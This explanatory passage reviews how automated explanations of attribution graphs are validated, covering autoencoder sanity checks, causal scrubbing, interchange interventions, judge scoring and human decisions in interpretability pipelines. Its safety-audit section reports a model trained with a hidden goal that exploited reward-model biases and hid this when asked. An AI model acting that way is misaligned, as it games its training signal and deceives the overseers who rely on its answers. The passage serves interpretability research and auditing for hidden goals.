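A trained language model doesn't remove the problem, because the features themselves may be partly arbitrary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In one version the decoder vectors never moved, in another the encoder vectors never moved, and in a third the decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting points. The headline comparison is:

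| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters for circuits because editing is a causal test. A feature can be useful for changing a model's output without being one of the units the model computes with. The baselines were only partly random, though, and the trained part may have compensated for the fixed part.

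Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. One recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the nodes of a graph are the right ones.

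These studies tested sparse autoencoders, and the scores may differ for the transcoders behind most attribution graphs. A matching control for circuit explanations would run graphs from a randomised model through the whole pipeline, from node labels to the written explanation. If the resulting explanations scored as well as those for a trained model, a high score would be weak evidence that an explanation describes learned computation. The published pipelines for labelling and grouping nodes don't appear to include this control.

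### Testing the circuit without the labels

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three requirements for a circuit into statistical tests: the circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be confined to the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits that researchers had built into a model came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met the requirements to varying degrees. Removing 20 percent of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

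If an account gives every edge a purpose, the purposes of some of those edges would be made up. But the tests don't use labels, so a circuit could pass all of them even if every label were wrong.

### Swapping activity that should be equivalent

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests claims about what the components represent. *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a model as a claim about which activity can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour. For example, if a component represents only the state, its activity on a Dallas prompt should be interchangeable with its activity on a Houston prompt. Researchers make all the swaps that the hypothesis allows, replace activity that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activity from random inputs, and check whether the model still works.

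One measure of success is the share of the model's performance that survives. Let L be the loss, a measure of error that is lower for better predictions:

share recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_original)

The baseline is a model whose outputs carry no information about the input. If the original loss is 2, the baseline loss is 6 and the loss after the swaps is 3, the share recovered is (6 − 3) / (6 − 2), or 75 percent.

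*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing as a way to test what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. In both cases, the tests led to a more refined explanation.

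An interchange intervention uses swaps that *should* change the answer. Researchers replace a component's activity with its activity from another run where, according to the hypothesis, it has a different value. They then check whether the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. This is the main test in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

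Here is an invented model that adds three numbers, *x* + *y* + *z*. According to the explanation, component P holds *x* + *y*, component Q holds *z*, and the model adds them. The original run is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The table compares the explanation's predictions with what would happen in two models that work differently:

| Swap | The explanation's prediction | If P holds *x* and Q holds *y* + *z* | If Q holds the whole sum and P does nothing |
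|---|---|---|---|
| P from 0 + 3 + 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Q from 7 + 7 + 3 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| P from 4 + 5 + 6 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Causal scrubbing uses swaps like the first two. Because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2, replacing P's activity should leave the answer at 6. A model in which P does nothing would also pass that test, but it would fail when researchers replace Q. The third swap, an interchange intervention, rules out both alternatives by itself. Without swaps, all three models give the same answer to every sum.

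Different experiments support different claims about P:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| P matters for the answer | Removing P changes the answer |
| P carries nothing relevant except *x* + *y* | The answer survives swaps between runs with the same *x* + *y* |
| P plays the role of *x* + *y* | Swaps between runs with different values produce the predicted answers |
| The algorithm describes the whole model | The predictions hold for every variable, alone and in combination, across the inputs |

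Ablating a labelled group usually supports only the claim that the group matters. Replacing Texas features with California ones is closer to an interchange intervention, because the swap should produce a specific answer, "Sacramento". The heads that Quirke labelled as adding clock times failed a test of this kind, although removing them had made the model's answers worse.

Causal scrubbing could expose some of the vague labels for arithmetic. If "digits" fully described what a feature contributes, replacing its activity on 36 with its activity on 41 would leave the sum correct. But a vague hypothesis can also pass the test without explaining anything. For example, the claim that a component depends on the entire prompt passes because it allows no swaps between different prompts.

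Both methods require someone to turn a verbal explanation into a precise hypothesis. The label "Texas" could mean that all cities in the state are equivalent, that only large ones are, or that the prompt's wording also matters. A language model could make that choice, but a test might then fail because of a bad translation rather than a bad explanation. Researchers also have to decide which part of the model corresponds to each part of the explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of the early methods, since testing the wrong correspondences can miss real structure.

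### Predicting an experiment from the account

A judge could avoid the formal hypothesis by reading an account and predicting the result of an experiment that the writer hasn't seen. Take an invented circuit in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and each group has an activity of 1 when it is on:

- The score for "Austin" is 3 × Texas + 2 × Dallas.
- The score for "Sacramento" is 3 × California.
- The score for "Houston" is always 1.5.

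The model gives the answer with the highest score, which is normally "Austin" with 5. Two accounts use the same correct labels:

- **Account A:** The model identifies Texas and then names its capital. It cannot answer without Texas.
- **Account B:** Dallas activates Texas. Both promote "Austin", Texas more strongly, and either is enough by itself.

One judge reads account A and another reads account B. A third knows the names of the groups but has no account, and relies on general knowledge:

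| Experiment | Result | Account A | Account B | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Texas | Austin | Another answer | Austin | Another answer |
| Remove Dallas, so that Texas also switches off | Houston | Another answer | Another answer | Another answer |
| Remove Dallas but keep Texas on | Austin | Austin | Austin | Austin |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
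| Correct predictions | | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Account A does not improve the judge's score, which is 75 percent with or without it. Removing Texas is the only experiment that distinguishes the two accounts. The California swap is a poor test because anyone who knows the capital of California can predict the result without an account. A fair test would therefore report the gain over a judge with no account, and include experiments for which general knowledge suggests the wrong answer.

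No published study appears to have tested accounts of attribution graphs this way. HyVE comes closest, because it records a predicted result before each experiment on a component. For 17 components, human raters scored from 0 to 2 whether these experiments would test the proposed roles. The average was 1.71 with GPT-5.4, 1.41 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 with Qwen3-Coder. But the same agent proposes the role, designs the experiment and interprets the result. It also tests components one at a time, so the account of how they interact could be wrong even if every role is correct.

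### Comparing explanations with published circuits

If researchers have already explained a circuit, an automated explanation can be scored by how well it agrees with theirs. Haklay and colleagues scored an agent this way on six circuits, which range from 8 to 64 attention heads. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups. GPT-5, as judge, matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one.

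This format is lenient because the judge has to choose a published description, so a poor explanation can count as correct if the alternatives fit even worse. The circuit for continuing a range of years has only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time.

Memorization of published papers could raise the scores further. Like Claude, GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized the indirect-object circuit, so the explainer and the judge may have been trained on the same paper. One of Claude's single-pass explanations used the published term "name mover", but most of its explanations used other words, which makes memorization hard to detect from the text. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude showed no direct recall of the paper but could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. The size of the effect is unknown, and scores weren't perfect even for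 the indirect-object circuit.

Khan and colleagues took several precautions. Besides using artificial circuits, they left out the two circuits for the indirect-object task and took their Llama addition circuit from a paper published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they tested. For the artificial circuits, they had two language models score every explanation and kept the lower score. On a sample of ten tasks, these scores agreed well with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for the roles of components and 0.80 for the task (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

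Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers exchanged the query-key parts of each pair of heads, then separately the output-value parts, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette, which for one head is

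(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative when heads are closer to another group than to their own. The table gives averages for the five circuits they report:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
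|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The automated groups are better than random but mostly worse than the published ones, and even the published groups are only loosely separated. In four of the circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published grouping. The exception was the Pythia circuit, which includes the head with the doubtful "previous token" description.

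The judge's memory cannot affect this score, but the agent's can, because an agent that remembered the published groups would get the same score as those groups. The score also tests only which heads belong together, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the silhouette.

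## Which decisions do the automated methods still leave to a person?

Language models can now label and group the features in an attribution graph for a few cents. Before anyone can score an explanation, people choose the question, the prompt and the settings, including how much of the graph to keep, and write down what counts as a good group. They also notice what the graph leaves out, design most of the experiments that could prove an explanation wrong, and decide what to claim.

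| Step | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour and prompts | Collect and filter candidate sentences | What to look for and which filters to use |
| Prune the graph | Rank nodes by influence | Where to cut |
| Label the features | Write a label for each one | What evidence the explainer sees |
| Group the features | Sort them by labels, rules or measured effects | How coarse the groups should be |
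| Find what is missing | Measure the influence of error nodes | Whether the gap hides the mechanism |
| Test the explanation | Run many steering experiments | Which result would count against it |
| State a conclusion | Draft an account | How much the evidence supports |

### Decisions built into the software

Some of these decisions are easy to overlook because researchers make them only once, when they write the software. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) point out that a researcher can trace each feature's role to the rule that assigned it, and can edit the result. But Birardi and Paulo chose the rules, the four roles and the three concepts to steer in each question. In Birardi's 2025 version of the method, a person also approved the concepts that the language model suggested before test prompts were written about them.

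Similarly, Patel and colleagues let GPT-5 mini choose the number of groups. This saves a person from sorting features, but someone still has to write the sorting instructions.

A person still has to choose how much to prune, because no score can determine the right balance between completeness and the number of nodes to read. On one acronym prompt, loosening the default pruning setting used by Ameisen and colleagues raised completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 but left about four times as many nodes. Tightening it halved the number of nodes but lowered completeness to 0.58. The best choice depends on whether the removed nodes matter for the question being studied, which is hard to know before reading them.

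### What a manual reading costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader working by hand can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. This is the usual estimate, but it rests on their impression of the work rather than a timed study. It applies to graphs on which the method succeeds, and checking the explanation takes extra time.

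Only about one prompt in four gave satisfying insight. If a researcher spent as long on each unsuccessful graph as on a successful one, one satisfying explanation would take four to eight hours, not counting validation.

Other papers repeat similar figures without measuring them. Patel and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues for a figure of one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo report about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. In the earlier account of the method, Birardi attributes the two-hour figure to a Neuronpedia podcast. In a first attempt at the Dallas graph, Birardi printed out the activations and annotated them by hand over several days. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues propose measuring how long researchers take to get from a new behaviour to a correct and validated hypothesis, which would give a firmer figure.

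The automated methods have clearer prices, but their running times are reported less consistently. Patel and colleagues' method costs about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph, depending on the graph's size, but they don't report how long it takes. At the estimated rate for CircuitLens, labelling 60 features would take one graphics processor about half an hour, although the labels could be reused in other graphs.

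A person who spends an hour or two studying the graph should understand the main routes through it. Patel and colleagues' method costs five cents and supplies named groups, but someone still has to work out how those groups produce the answer.

### One thousand graphs, two findings

When annotating a graph takes little work, researchers can search many graphs for ones worth a person's time. Patel and colleagues tried this with 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them preceded by a complete sentence for context. They kept a sentence only if Gemma-2-2B's most likely next token matched the real next word and the model gave it a probability of at most 80 percent. They also excluded sentences whose next word carried little meaning, such as "the". Only a few percent of the candidates passed.

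These filters avoid many dull graphs, but they also exclude every sentence for which Gemma's top prediction was wrong. A researcher studying the model's mistakes would need different prompts.

At $0.05 each, annotating 1,000 graphs would cost about $50, not counting the judge. Reading them all by hand at one to two hours each would take one person 25 to 50 working weeks. GPT-5.4, the judge, rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five points:

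- whether it contains a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of steps
- whether it computes several answers or routes in parallel
- whether its main groups represent ideas more abstract than the words in the prompt
- whether the mechanism differs from what a knowledgeable person would expect
- whether it has any other notable structure.

The instructions illustrate these points with published findings, such as the Texas step in the Dallas graph and the two paths in addition. These examples may favour graphs that resemble known ones, although the last two points allow for unexpected findings. The judge receives the prompt, the prediction, the groups and descriptions of the most influential features. The published template doesn't include the graph's edges, so the judge has to decide from names and descriptions whether the groups form a chain.

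Patel and colleagues used the ratings to select ten graphs, read them by hand and found two interesting. One was the "North Fork" graph with its river groups. The other came from the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continues with "Animated". Gemma's most likely continuations each name a different award category, and the graph has a group for each category, including animation and documentary. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model promotes several possible answers in parallel. This is plausible but not very surprising, since something in the model has to promote each likely answer.

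Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the judge rejected. A reviewer could estimate the number by reading a random sample of the other 990, but a precise estimate would require reading many graphs. If the reviewer read 50 and found none interesting, up to about 6 percent of the 990, or nearly 60 graphs, could still be interesting at the 95 percent confidence level.

### What it takes to show planning

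Patel and colleagues report no steering experiment for the "North Fork" graph, so the idea that its river features reflect planning remains a hypothesis.

An earlier case had much stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering at a single token affected the final word only when that token was the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

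This evidence depends on where the features were active, which Patel and colleagues' method doesn't use. Before running a steering experiment on the river features, a person would have to find their positions in the original graph. The group names are a reason to run that experiment, but they can't replace it.

Ignoring position is often harmless. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature is often active on several neighbouring tokens, usually with similar connections at each one. But position sometimes matters, as it does in the poem, and a person needs to judge when.

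### What human readers use that the pipelines omit

According to Birardi, people usually read a graph backwards from the output. They find the most influential nodes and check the passages that activate them, then group the nodes and revise the groups by trial and error. Working backwards keeps their attention on what each node contributes to the answer. GPT-5 mini also reads the most influential features first, but without edges it can't trace a path from one to the next.

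A feature's neighbours can also change how a person reads its label. Ameisen and colleagues labelled abstract features in the middle layers by looking at connected features as well as passages and promoted tokens. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

One feature in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Only its connection with Texas matters in that graph, so it belongs with the other Texas features. In a graph about a Texas court, its legal meaning might matter more. A fixed label isn't enough to decide how to group the feature, because the relevant part of its meaning depends on the prompt.

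People also skip nodes that are important but uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues note that many features in addition graphs only represent that the prompt contains numbers, or promote numbers in general. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it produces the right number. Most of GPT-5 mini's groups for addition are of this kind, and a person who knows what the graph should explain would keep looking for features that explain it.

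### Noticing what is missing

A person also has to notice when a neat graph explains very little. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, for a program that searches for passwords. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

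A labelling pipeline could produce a sensible "refusal" group from an attribution graph even when error nodes hold part of the computation, because those nodes have no labels that could conflict with the group. Completeness and replacement scores can reveal a large gap, but not whether the missing part is routine or the part the researcher most needs to understand.

Some causes don't appear in the graph at all, even as error nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. The graph shows only active features, so it omits these when the question is about a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin", then looking at features active in at least one of the two. A person had to think of that comparison, because the first graph contained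 no sign that anything was missing.

### Choosing a test and deciding what it shows

To steer a group, someone has to choose how strongly to change it and over which layers. In their acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that gave each group the largest effect on the output. This can show that a group can affect the answer, but it probably overstates the effect in a typical setting. Birardi and Paulo's search for successful swaps has a similar problem. Both tests would be more convincing if the researchers chose the settings in advance.

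A result can also look more meaningful than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. On its own, this result suggests that the model added 9 to itself to get the last digit, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12. The model answered 91, and the researchers advise caution about such interpretations.

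The consequences are more serious in safety audits. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model exploited known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and had learned not to reveal this when asked. In a set of 100 short questions and statements, one feature related to the biases was active on all of them when they were formatted as a dialogue, but on only one when they were not.

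The graphs helped explain some of the model's odd behaviour. It often followed a requested poem with a second poem about writing the first, and suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this addition from about 48 to 12 percent. The model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph showed only a weak route from the bias features to "Chocolate" and stronger routes through general cooking features, yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A reader who relied only on edge sizes might have dismissed the bias features.

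The researchers already knew which goal to look for, so this case doesn't show that graphs can reveal an unknown one. They warn that the method could easily miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. A person using a graph in an audit has to make that limit clear, because readers can easily mistake a fluent account of the nodes the method found for evidence that the model has no problems.

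### Can agents take over the remaining steps?

Some of these steps look ready for automation. Patel and colleagues plan for future methods to use each feature's layer, position and edges, which are already in the graph. They also suspect that better instructions could recover the known structure of addition. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues ask whether agents could handle the whole process, from proposing a hypothesis to testing it. HyVE already proposes and tests roles for single components, mostly in very small circuits. Software is also well suited to exhaustive searches, such as trying every layer and token to find where a computation takes place.

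The argument for independent human checks is that the explainer and the judge can make the same mistake. In Patel and colleagues' feature detection test, for example, all three judges read labels written by GPT-5 mini. An agent that relies on those labels could repeat an error in them even if it has access to every edge.

Human readers make mistakes too. Ameisen and colleagues say that people's interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. A person who only approves a finished account may accept a plausible error that the judge also accepted. The check is more independent if the reviewer studies the passages and edges before seeing the automatic label, or predicts an experiment's result before reading the account.

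Agents will probably take over backward tracing and routine steering sooner than the choice of what to test. A program can check whether a swap made the model answer "Sacramento", but no published score would have led a researcher to compare Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin.
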